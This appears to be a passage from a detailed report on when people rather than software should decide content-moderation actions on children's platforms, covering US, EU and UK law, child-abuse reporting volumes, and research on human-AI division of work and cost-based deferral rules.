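The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, disagreed. It compared the case with one the Supreme Court decided in 1980, in which someone received a parcel of films by mistake, read the explicit descriptions on the boxes and called the FBI. The agents needed a warrant to watch the films because the recipient had only read the boxes. Google's code was also a label, and it gave less detail than the descriptions on the boxes. By opening the files, the officer learned exactly what they showed and could confirm they were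 illegal. The Ninth Circuit vacated Wilson's conviction.

A Google employee had once looked at the images behind the hashes, and if those were identical to Wilson's, he may have had no privacy left in his files for the officer to invade. Berzon answered that the government hadn't proved the files were exact duplicates, and that even if they were, an employee who looked at somebody else's copy had not searched Wilson's. The disagreement is partly about whether privacy protects the contents of a picture, which an exact match has already revealed, or a person's own files, which someone must open before the police can claim to be repeating a search.

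Courts disagree about whether the police need a warrant. In 2020 the California Court of Appeal ruled that the police had been allowed to open the same four images without one. Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit’s Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment* (2021), a law firm's note, says the federal ruling added to a growing tension among appeals courts. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held in *United States v. Maher* (2024) that a hash match doesn't let the police open an image without a warrant, but said the match may well be enough to obtain one.

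Courts can still exclude evidence if the police open a reported image without a warrant before a reviewer at the platform has seen it. In the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Holmes* (2024), the government conceded that a search had been unlawful under *Wilson*, and the court rejected its argument that a second agent would have found the same evidence lawfully.

A company can make this less likely without having staff open every matched file. Berzon accepted that the officer might have obtained a warrant if he had told the magistrate more about how Google screened for abuse images. A report that explains how the software made the match and states whether a person viewed each file would give the police much of what they need for a warrant. San Diego's task force now obtains a warrant whenever the company hasn't viewed the images.

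### Reports in 2025 and 2026

Once companies know of an apparent offence, US law requires them to report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible, but it doesn't require them to search for abuse images. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call* explains that the REPORT Act of 2024 extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, which means communicating with a child online to commit a sexual offence or abduction. The Act also raised the maximum fines for companies that knowingly fail to report.

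NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, or about 58,000 a day, while Roblox's Sentinel contributed to about seven a day. Reports of online enticement rose by 158% to 1.4 million. Many more reports therefore depend on what people meant by their messages, which can't be determined by matching files against a list of hashes.

Urgente24's *La IA multiplicó el abuso sexual infantil online* cites an example that Kevin Roughton, who commands North Carolina's task force on crimes against children, gave Bloomberg. Teenagers playing video games swap crude insults, and software reports one of them for sexually soliciting a minor. Roughton said his team spends much of its time on cases that any human reviewer would immediately see were not crimes. North Carolina received more than 52,000 reports in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before.

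Officers in New Mexico made similar complaints during the state's lawsuit against Meta. According to Arab48's *تقارير الذكاء الاصطناعي من "ميتا" تربك تحقيقات استغلال الأطفال* (2026), special agent Benjamin Zwiebel testified that Meta sends many reports but that they are often useless. Another officer said that the thousands of reports sent each month often lack the images, videos or text needed to investigate. NCMEC has no power to withhold such reports from the police. Meta replied that it has supported investigators for years and that the US Justice Department has praised its fast cooperation.

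It isn't clear how many reports software sends without human review. NCMEC's annual figures don't count them separately. Meta says it acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97% before any user reported them, but those figures don't show how often a person checked what the software had found. The officers' complaints don't establish the number either, because a company can omit the user's location from a report that a person has checked. Some officers blame the new law, since a company that fears a fine has good reason to report when in doubt.

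Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) say in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* that the reporting system leads to rescues and arrests, though many people believe it falls short of its potential. In 2025 NCMEC identified more than 53,000 reports that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. That is about one report in 400, so useless reports can do harm if they delay the urgent ones.

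### Deciding who has to look

Having a person open every matched file would avoid some legal disputes and catch some mistakes in the lists. But staff would repeatedly see horrific material that others had already judged. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were unique. At five seconds each, viewing the 15.5 million duplicates would take about 21,500 hours, or a year of full-time work for a dozen people.

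The children in the pictures also have an interest in limiting human review. One child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports to NCMEC over 20 years. If someone had to view every copy, strangers would see that child's abuse each time, almost always without learning anything new. NCMEC uses hash matching partly to spare its staff from viewing the same images repeatedly. It seems better to have software remove and report images that closely match a carefully checked list, and to have trained staff review a small sample for errors.

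New images need a person's judgement, because a classifier's guess is too weak a basis for accusing someone of a crime. Human review can also invade a child's privacy, as it did when strangers at Google saw intimate photographs of Mark's son, who had a medical problem. But a mistaken report exposes a child to still more strangers, so one careful look by a trained reviewer can protect privacy overall. People also struggle to classify some images. Investigators in Minnesota described several colleagues crowding round a screen to work out whether a child was real or AI-generated, which can take hours.

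A children's learning platform may be able to improve its reports without anyone looking at more images. NCMEC names 12 companies that gave too little information in more than half of their 2025 reports to show where the offence took place. They include Padlet, an online noticeboard popular with teachers, and Lightspeed Systems, which sells monitoring software to schools. A platform that knows which school a pupil attends could have staff add the location, time and surrounding messages without opening the picture.

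## What the law says about leaving the decision to software

The appeal in *Wilson* depended on whether anyone had opened a file before the police did. Laws on a platform's own moderation require a person to be involved at other points, such as when a child complains or when a decision would seriously affect someone. None of the laws below requires a person to read every flagged comment, and most let software act first.

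### Complaints in the European Union

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), software can remove a child's game or suspend her account without human involvement. If she complains, the online platform can't leave the decision on her complaint to software alone. Article 20(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires suitably qualified staff to supervise these decisions.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025), users can complain about decisions including whether to remove or hide an item, suspend all or part of a service, or suspend an account. A mute that stops a child from commenting but lets her keep making games would probably count as suspending part of the service. Users can also complain about a decision to leave an item up, so a child who reported a cruel comment could complain that it is still there.

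"Supervision" could mean that a person considers each complaint, or that a person oversees the software that decides complaints and checks only a few of them. The rest of the sentence favours the first reading, because if nobody looked at a complaint, software alone decided it. A large company may be able to afford to have people review every complaint. EU users made about 3.13 million appeals to Roblox in 2025. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 104,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 60 full-time staff.

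Article 19, quoted in EdLaw's *Online-platform gate and protection of minors*, exempts micro and small enterprises from Article 20 and almost all the rest of its section. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. The exemption applies however many children use the service, unless the Commission has designated the service a very large platform. A small enterprise with 30 employees and two million pupils could therefore let software decide every complaint without breaching Article 20. Article 17 would still require it to give users reasons for its moderation decisions, including whether it used automated means.

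Being used by schools doesn't exempt a platform from the DSA, but the Act defines an online platform as a service that makes what users post available to the public. Comments on a public Scratch project fit that definition. A child's private chat with Khanmigo doesn't, and a noticeboard that only one class can open probably doesn't either.

### Which items need human review

Under Article 28 of the DSA, online platforms accessible to minors must take proportionate measures to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. The same small companies are exempt. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says the other platforms should make human review available, alongside automated review, for "reported accounts or content that the provider suspects" could harm minors.

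That phrase has at least two possible meanings. It may cover every reported account plus any content the platform suspects is risky, or it may cover only accounts and content that someone has reported and the platform also finds suspicious. Under the second reading, no person would need to look at a threatening message that software flags but no child reports. The first reading fits the purpose of the guidelines better, because a frightened child may not report anything.

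On either reading, the review only has to be "available". Software may therefore hide a suspicious item at once, and a person can then decide whether to restore it.

The guidelines also call for moderation that works 24 hours a day, with at least one employee on call for emergencies. A single moderator on a 40-hour week would leave about three-quarters of the week uncovered. When staff can't review everything at once, platforms should consider how likely and serious the harm is, how many children it may affect and how vulnerable they are. Reports from minors should take priority.

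A child can't get a person's attention if the report form is too hard for her to find or use. The Commission's example of poor practice is an invented learning platform called SadLearn, for users aged 6 to 18. Its reporting form takes four links to reach, offers 15 categories with no space for the child's own words, and is available only in English written for adults.

The Commission wants platforms to refer children to a support line immediately when they search for, share or report harmful material. Software can do this without waiting for a moderator, and this would be better than having a school chatbot alert a teacher and give the child no answer. But AI support tools shouldn't be the main way a platform interacts with children.

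The Commission will use the guidelines as a "significant and meaningful benchmark" when it judges whether a platform complies with Article 28, but they aren't binding, and following them doesn't guarantee compliance. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively.

### Automated decisions about a person

Data protection law covers the small companies and private chats that these parts of the DSA leave out. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For a classroom tool, the controller may be the school, the company or both.

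Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

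A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, adds that "such measure should not concern a child". Recitals guide interpretation but don't create rules by themselves, and Article 22 doesn't mention children, so the recital isn't a complete ban on automated decisions about them. But it makes the exceptions a risky basis for expelling a ten-year-old from a platform without human involvement.

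Much depends on which decisions are significant. Blocking one comment that a child can reword probably isn't significant, but permanently banning her from the site where her teacher sets homework may well be. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns that decisions with little impact on most people could be significant for children (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, where ADM means automated decision-making).

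### The SCHUFA ruling

A company may try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on the software's decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends lenders the score. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

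The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have had trouble getting an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't have had to give one and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

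The same could happen with a monitoring tool. Suppose a vendor sends a school bullying scores for its pupils, and the head suspends nearly every pupil who scores above 0.9. The vendor might be making an automated decision under Article 22 even though the head signs each suspension. If parents ask why their child was suspended, the head may be able to tell them only the score.

The ruling rests on a factual finding about how heavily banks relied on the score, as the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. A school that often disagreed with its vendor would be in a different position. The case also involved two organisations. A platform that runs its own classifier and employs its own moderators can't pass responsibility between companies, so the issue there is whether the moderators really take part in the decision.

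A platform would need to show what its moderators examined and what they did when the software was wrong. Their rate of agreement with the software isn't enough, because careful moderators working with accurate software can agree with it about as often as banks that follow almost every score. Of the 40 highest-scoring comments in the earlier example, a careful moderator would confirm 38, and one who read nothing would confirm all 40.

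### The UK since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The ICO describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

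In Britain, a platform can now generally let software make a significant decision alone if it tells the person about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. An automatic permanent ban could therefore be lawful there with these safeguards, while in Germany it would need one of the three exceptions. The safeguards protect children less than they appear to, because a child usually has to ask for human intervention.

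The rules are stricter when a decision uses sensitive information, such as data about health or sexual orientation. Software may then make a significant decision alone only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law provides a basis and there is also a substantial public interest. If a girl asks an AI tutor whether it is normal to fancy other girls and the software emails her mother without review, the platform may have made a significant decision using information about her sexual orientation. Unless one of those justifications applied, a person would have needed to really consider whether to send the email.

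The ICO notes that the new articles don't specifically mention children. But ICO guidance summarised by Mondaq advises organisations to avoid automated decisions about children "wherever possible".

### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, says involvement is meaningful if a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A person who only applies the software's result is not meaningfully involved.

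In one ICO case study, recruitment software rates applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review them all but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button, so the same employer can make human decisions about some applicants and automated decisions about others.

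The same problem would arise if moderators carefully read doubtful comments, such as those scored 0.5, but confirmed high-scoring ones at a glance. Banning a child over a comment scored 0.95 still wouldn't be a human decision. The platform could have moderators properly review all significant decisions, or accept that some are automated and provide the safeguards.

The words "before it takes effect" also exclude checks made afterwards. Roblox's reviewers look for mistakes after software has closed a server, which can improve the system but doesn't involve a person in the original decision. Not every closure is legally significant, and most players can join another server.

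The reviewer may also need information that the software didn't use, because reviewers otherwise tend to rely on the software's output. The ICO made this point, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). For the Google reviewer who saw Mark's photographs, that information would have included the nurse's request.

The ICO's *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?* applies the idea to moderation, although the page still describes the old Article 22. A classifier that removes every video above a chosen confidence score makes solely automated decisions. A tool that removes only exact matches to a list checked by people doesn't necessarily do so, because people have already decided what the listed material is. Tools that go beyond exact matches, including those that recognise altered copies of an image,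 are more likely to make solely automated decisions.

Somebody has judged the listed file itself, which makes this case different from the one in the ICO's recruitment report. The report says that people who design a scoring system don't thereby take part in its decisions, and those people never judged the applicant.

Some of this may change. The ICO's consultation on new guidance closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions is also due, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026).

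### Personal details under American law

The US children's privacy rule, known as COPPA after the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, lets software act alone on the most common risk in children's chat, which is a child sharing personal information. An operator generally needs a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, and letting the child post it publicly counts as collecting it.

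Before 2013, an operator could avoid this only by deleting all the personal information from a post before it appeared, which no automatic filter could guarantee. The 2013 revision requires "reasonable measures" to delete "all or virtually all" of it, from the operator's records as well as the post. The rule doesn't define "virtually all" as a percentage. Roblox's filter, with 98% recall on the company's own English test, would have failed the old standard but arguably meets the new one.

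COPPA gives operators a reason to catch as many phone numbers as possible but no comparable reason to avoid blocking innocent messages. An operator faces no penalty under this rule if its filter stops a child from mentioning a stream, so it needs other reasons to prevent such mistakes.

The US children's privacy rule, COPPA, covers commercial services aimed at children under 13, and others that know they are collecting information from children that young. Small companies aren't exempt, but non-profits generally are, so the rule probably doesn't cover the Scratch Foundation or Khan Academy. Schools can sometimes consent on parents' behalf when a company uses the information only for education.

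### Ofcom's codes

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to services where users can encounter each other's content, whatever the size of the company. It exempts some services that schools and childcare providers run themselves for education, but a company's platform is not exempt just because schools use it.

Ofcom's children's code, in force since July 2025, asks services that children are likely to use to review content they suspect is harmful to children, such as bullying or encouragement of self-harm, and to act on it quickly. Large services, and smaller ones with several kinds of risk, should also set targets for speed and accuracy and give moderators enough training and resources. The code doesn't generally specify whether a person or software must make the decision, so a provider can follow it without having a human at every step.

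When software looks for near-copies of known abuse images on certain large or high-risk services, Ofcom says people should review an appropriate proportion of the matches. More accurate software needs less review, and reviewers should start with the matches most likely to be wrong.

Taylor Wessing's *European Commission guidelines on protection of minors under the Digital Services Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that many of the EU recommendations will be familiar to companies covered by the UK Act. The EU guidelines differ from the UK Act on human review, which the guidelines expressly recommend for risky content.

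The Online Safety Act also requires services to handle complaints, including those from users who had a post removed or an account banned because the service judged their content illegal. According to the ICO, handling these complaints may help a company meet its data protection duties but doesn't replace them. If software alone made a significant decision about a child, the child must still be able to reach a person.

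### The rules side by side

| Rule | Decision covered | Human role required |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 20(6) | Complaints about removals, mutes, account suspensions and refusals to act | Qualified staff must supervise, and software can't decide alone |
| EU guidelines on Article 28 | Moderation of reported accounts and content that may put minors at risk | Human review should be available, with an employee on call at all hours |
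| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Real involvement in the decision, unless an exception applies |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same kinds of decision | A person on request; real involvement beforehand if the decision uses sensitive data, with narrow exceptions |
| COPPA | Deleting personal information from children's public posts | None |
| Online Safety Act and Ofcom's codes | Moderation of illegal content and content harmful to children, and complaints about it | No general requirement; on some services, people should check a share of near-matches to known abuse images |

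## A fact-checking experiment: automate the confident cases, give people the rest

The law requires a person to be involved in some cases, such as complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act. For everything else, a platform has to work out where a person would improve decisions enough to justify the time. Little of the evidence on this comes from children's comments, but a large experiment on fact-checking is a starting point.

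In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) asked American adults to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. The economists first measured how well people did at different levels of AI confidence. They then used the results to design ways of dividing the work between people and software, and tested five designs on new participants.

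### How people used the AI's score

In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true. They saw a link to a Google search beside each statement, along with an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that it was true. GPT-4o had no internet access. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and found out after every statement whether they had been right.

The researchers had calibrated the scores beforehand. They sorted about 42,000 statements into 200 groups by GPT-4o's raw score, then replaced each raw score with the share of statements in its group that were true.

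Participants got 73.5% of the statements right, and would have got 73.3% if they had always followed the AI. But people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's score was between 0.33 and 0.69, people beat the AI. At 0.5, where following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, they got 62% right. Below 0.33 and above 0.69, they would have done better by copying the AI.

The researchers' estimates suggest that people overruled a confident AI mainly because they overrated their own judgement, rather than because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's tendency to give the AI too little weight would have added only 0.1. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was sure, spending about 40% less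 time on a statement scored 1 than on one scored 0.5, but this harmed their judgement only modestly.

Professionals may make different mistakes. In an earlier study that Agarwal and colleagues cite, radiologists gave the AI too little weight but didn't overrate themselves. In other experiments, people accepted AI answers too readily. A platform would need to find out which problem its moderators have, because showing a moderator how often she is wrong won't help much if the problem is that she distrusts the software.

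### Five ways to divide the work

In September 2024, 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five designs. People decided every statement in three of the designs, while in the other two, software decided the confident cases and people decided the rest. The figures below cover all the statements, including those that software decided, which took no human time.

| Who decided | What people saw | Correct | Human time per statement |
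|---|---|---|---|
| People decided everything | No AI score | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decided everything | The AI's score | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decided everything | One of three scores: 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81 | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| Software decided the confident cases | No AI score | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Software decided the confident cases | The AI's score | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

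The two designs that automated the confident cases did best, and they used less than half the human time. They also beat the AI working alone, which would have been 73.3% accurate. Hiding the score from people in these designs lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, a difference small enough to be chance.

Hiding the score did so little harm because software had already handled the statements for which it was most useful, such as those scoring 0.95. The statements left for people had scores from about 0.4 to 0.67. Participants who weren't shown scores still knew that 57% of the statements in the batch were true. Learning that a particular statement had a 45% chance of being true would have added very little, and they would still have had to look it up.

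Combining each participant's answer with the AI's score would also have added little. The researchers calculated that a computer doing this in the best possible way would have been 75.3% accurate, only 0.4 percentage points more than dividing the statements between people and the AI.

If software has already acted on the clear cases, a platform may lose almost no accuracy by hiding the score on the others so that reviewers judge them independently. But when people had to decide every case, hiding the score lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 68.9%, because they lost the confident scores too. A platform that wants a person to decide every ban would probably do better to let the reviewer form a judgement before seeing the score, though Agarwal and colleagues didn't test that sequence.

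People who saw one of three possible scores did as well as those who saw the exact score. Moderators may therefore need to see only "unlikely", "unsure" or "likely", and a figure such as 0.87 could make the software seem more precise than it is.

### The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-4o was a leading model at the time of the experiment, but AI has improved a lot since then, so the team ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements. With web search, it got 86.4% right by itself. The researchers estimated that the best division of work would send 13.9% of the statements to people and raise accuracy to 86.7%. With GPT-4o, the best division sent people 45.5% of the same statements.

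Human review would still help with Sol, but much less than with GPT-4o. For every 1,000 statements, passing 455 to people adds about 23 correct answers with GPT-4o. With Sol, passing 139 to people adds about four, or one for every 35 statements checked. Most of those 139 have scores near 0.33 or 0.69, where people and the AI are about equally accurate. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's score, accuracy would fall to 83.0%, which is lower than Sol's accuracy on its own.

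No participants worked with Sol, so the researchers calculated these figures by assuming that people would be as accurate at each Sol score as they were at the same GPT-4o score. This may overestimate people's accuracy. Participants could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't, which probably explains part of their advantage. If Sol has searched and is still unsure, a person may not find the answer either.

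Sol's true accuracy is probably also higher than the measured 86.4%. The researchers examined 20 of its apparent mistakes and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Moderation data probably has the same problem, since people often disagree about whether a comment is bullying.

### What each mistake costs

A children's platform shouldn't copy the thresholds of 0.33 and 0.69. The experiment used untrained participants and politically neutral factual statements that they could look up. A moderator can't look up whether "you should quit" was a joke between friends, and rarely finds out whether a decision was right. About two-thirds of the statements were true, whereas only a small share of children's comments break a rule, so most confident scores on a children's site would be low.

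The finding that people help most where software is unsure seems more likely to apply to moderation, especially if the moderator can see something the software didn't use, such as the children's earlier messages. But the experiment treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and in moderation they aren't. Leaving up a threat is worse than deleting a joke, and wrongly reporting a father to the police is far worse than wrongly deleting his comment.

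A simple rule takes these differences into account. Let p be the calibrated probability that an item is a breach. The operator has to put a number on three costs: C_review for having a person check an item, C_miss for leaving up a breach, and C_wrongful for acting against an innocent item. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right and decides at once. The average cost of each option is then:

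- Leave the item up: p × C_miss
- Act automatically: (1 − p) × C_wrongful
- Send it to a person: C_review

Leaving the item up is better than review when p is below C_review ÷ C_miss. Acting automatically is better than review when p is above 1 − C_review ÷ C_wrongful. A person should decide when p is between those two thresholds.

Suppose a review counts as a loss of 1, a missed breach as a loss of 20 and a wrongful removal as a loss of 5. The lower threshold is 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05, and the upper one is 1 − 1 ÷ 5 = 0.80. Here are the average losses for three comments.

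| Probability of a breach | Leave it up | Remove it automatically | Send it to a person | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 1 | Leave it up |
| 0.30 | 6 | 3.5 | 1 | Send it to a person |
| 0.90 | 18 | 0.5 | 1 | Remove it automatically |

If the action is a police report, a mistake might do 1,000 units of harm instead of 5. The upper threshold then rises to 1 − 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.999. Few platforms could show that their scores are reliable at that level. Even if staff checked 1,000 items with such scores and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about three in 1,000. A person should therefore check nearly every police report. The most likely exception is an exact match to a carefully checked list of known abuse images.

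The penalties are value judgements, and writing them down makes them easier to debate. An operator who sets the penalty at 5 for a wrongful removal and 20 for a miss is accepting that deleting four innocent comments is as bad as leaving up one harmful one. Some parents would think that ratio too low for threats and too high for mild swearing, so it makes sense to set separate penalties for each kind of breach.

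With these costs, review is never worthwhile if it costs more than 4. At a probability of 0.2, where the choice is hardest, leaving the comment up and removing it both cost 4 on average, so a review that costs 5 would be worse than choosing either option without one.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) traces the idea to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970, the first about machines that recognise printed characters. Engineers call it the reject option because the machine leaves an item unclassified, not because it rejects the child's comment. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which either kind of error counts as a loss of 1 and passing an item on counts as a loss of 0.2. The machine should then classify an item only when the probability that it belongs to a given class is below 0.2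 or above 0.8. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general rule, which also covers unequal losses, that an item should be passed on whenever the expected loss from classifying it is at least as large as the loss from passing it on.

### Reviewers make mistakes too

The rule so far assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, but the fact-checkers were far from perfect. Lykouris and Weng describe later models that also count the reviewer's own errors as a drawback of asking for review.

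Suppose a moderator clears 10% of the real breaches she sees and removes 5% of the innocent comments. With the costs above, sending her a comment costs 1 + 2p + 0.25 × (1 − p), and the range of probabilities worth reviewing shrinks from 0.05–0.80 to about 0.07–0.56. If a comment has a 0.7 probability of being a breach, automatic removal costs 1.5. A perfect reviewer would be the better choice at a cost of 1, but review by this moderator costs about 2.5.

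If a moderator approves every removal without checking it, review costs 1 more than automatic removal at every score under this rule, because she repeats all the software's mistakes and adds the cost of her own time. A platform whose moderators work like this can automate more decisions or help them review better, for instance by giving them more time and showing them more of the conversation. Where the law requires real human involvement, only the second option is available.

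Chow's rule counts human time as a cost, but Agarwal and colleagues treated it as free when they chose the best design. Their design gave software the confident cases only because people made more mistakes on them than the software did. A real platform also has reason to save its moderators' time, but those moderators may be more accurate than the experiment's participants.

### Scores that can't be trusted

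All these thresholds depend on calibrated scores. Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible to obtain in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are very inaccurate, though small errors may not matter much. Fumera's group proposed separate thresholds for different classes of item.

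Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, show how far off a classifier's scores can be. They trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and tested it on comments from Reddit, a discussion site. Only 58% of the Reddit comments it scored 0.93 or higher were toxic. An operator using the thresholds above would have let software remove all of these comments. Because 42% of them were not toxic, each removal would have cost 2.1 on average, more than twice as much as a review.

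The team had also let a version of its model report comments in one Reddit community. The moderators asked the team to switch it off because it raised so many false alarms.

A platform can fix some of this by recalibrating, as the fact-checking researchers did. Staff label a sample of the platform's own comments, group them by score and work out the share of breaches in each group. This takes a lot of labelling. The researchers had about 200 statements in each group on average, and a small learning platform may not see 200 high-scoring comments in a month. It could start with a few wide groups and leave more decisions to people until it has more data.

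Lai and colleagues tested another approach, which they called conditional delegation. People chose keywords in advance, and the model could act only on comments containing them, however toxic it judged other comments to be. If someone chose "stupid", the software would report a comment containing that word only if the model also judged it toxic. The researchers compared this with the model working alone and with the simpler rules that many Reddit moderators already used, which report every comment containing a chosen word.

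The 240 participants were crowdworkers, most of whom knew little about moderation or AI, but their choices made the model more precise on both Wikipedia and Reddit comments. On Wikipedia comments, combining their choices with the model also beat simple keyword rules. One of the most useful words was "you", which would be useless as a keyword by itself but worked well because the model could distinguish an attack from an ordinary reference to someone.

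On Reddit, where the model was weaker, the combination did no better than simple keyword rules. Some slurs there were such reliable signs of a toxic comment that the model added little. Showing participants a list of the words the model relied on most helped them work faster, but also seems to have led them to a common swear word that Reddit users often type harmlessly. People who choose where to trust a model therefore need to see how it performs on their own platform's comments, not just which words it relies on most.

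The classifier is now old, and the study measured precision more than missed breaches, because comments outside the chosen rules received no action. The approach could still suit a platform that doesn't trust its classifier's scores. Staff might let software act alone on phone numbers, where mistakes are rare and easy to undo, but never on the word "kill", which a child might use when talking about a monster in a game or about harming herself.

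### When the queue gets long

The cost rule also assumes that a reviewer is available. In practice, each item in the queue delays the items behind it, and the delay is longer on a Monday afternoon, when pupils are online, than on a quiet Sunday morning.

Lykouris and Weng built a mathematical model of a moderation queue. When a post arrives, software provisionally leaves it up or takes it down, and decides whether to send it to a person as well. A wrong provisional decision keeps doing harm until a person reviews the post. Fixed thresholds for sending posts to review work badly here because they overload reviewers at busy times and leave them idle at quiet times, when they could be correcting the software's mistakes.

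Lykouris and Weng's method sends a post to a person only if review is expected to prevent more harm than it causes by making other posts wait. It estimates the harm from waiting by counting similar posts already in the queue. In a simulation where the number of reviewers repeatedly dropped from nine to two and recovered, the method stayed close to an ideal benchmark, while five simpler methods did much worse. One of the five adjusted to changes in staffing and in the number of new posts but ignored how many were waiting.

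The same idea fits into the cost rule if the cost of review rises with the queue. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of Chow's rule in which that cost can vary by item. If a long queue raises it from 1 to 2, the lower threshold for removing a comment rises from 0.05 to 0.10 and the upper one falls from 0.80 to 0.60. For a police report, the upper threshold barely moves, from 0.999 to 0.998. A longer queue therefore shifts minor decisions to software and leaves the most serious ones with people, as a platform should want.

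Changing the threshold with the workload is unfair, because a person would review a comment scored 0.7 on Sunday but software would remove one with the same score on Monday. A child is unlikely to accept that the moderators were busy as a reason. For items that can wait, such as a finished game, the platform could keep the threshold fixed and accept a longer delay.

The queue should also include some items with scores outside the middle range. A message with a 2% chance of being grooming may deserve review before one with a 50% chance of being mildly rude, because a mistake about the first would do much more harm. Lykouris and Weng make a similar point about types of post that are usually harmless but vary a lot in how much harm they do. Software that compares only average harm would pass over them.

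Their model has important limits. It assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, and they tested it on simulated posts. It also needs an estimate of how long each post will keep attracting readers, which may be less than a minute for a line of live chat.

Another simulation by Lykouris and Weng shows how a queue can hide a problem from the operator. It had two types of post, and 95% of the second type were harmful, but the software could learn this only from reviewers' decisions. Posts of the first type stayed relevant for longer, so one version of the software always gave them priority. In 100,000 rounds, it never sent a post of the second type to a reviewer, so it never learned that they were harmful. They fixed this by occasionally prioritizing a post that the software needed to learn about, with no more than one such post waiting at a time.

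## Experiments on reviewers who are shown the AI's answer

Passing an item to a person helps only if the person corrects some of the software's mistakes. A moderator usually knows that software flagged an item, and may see the software's score, before forming an opinion. Researchers have tested how this affects people by showing them deliberately wrong AI answers. None of the experiments below used children's comments, and only a few involved moderation.

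### Checking an AI's figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 American crowdworkers to check figures from companies' greenhouse gas reports. On each screen, the crowdworkers saw a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and were asked whether the statement was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models make with such tables.

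Each participant checked ten tables under randomly assigned conditions. Some had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while others only had to click "incorrect". The AI's figures for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong. Half the participants could also win a small bonus for accuracy. The results cover only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

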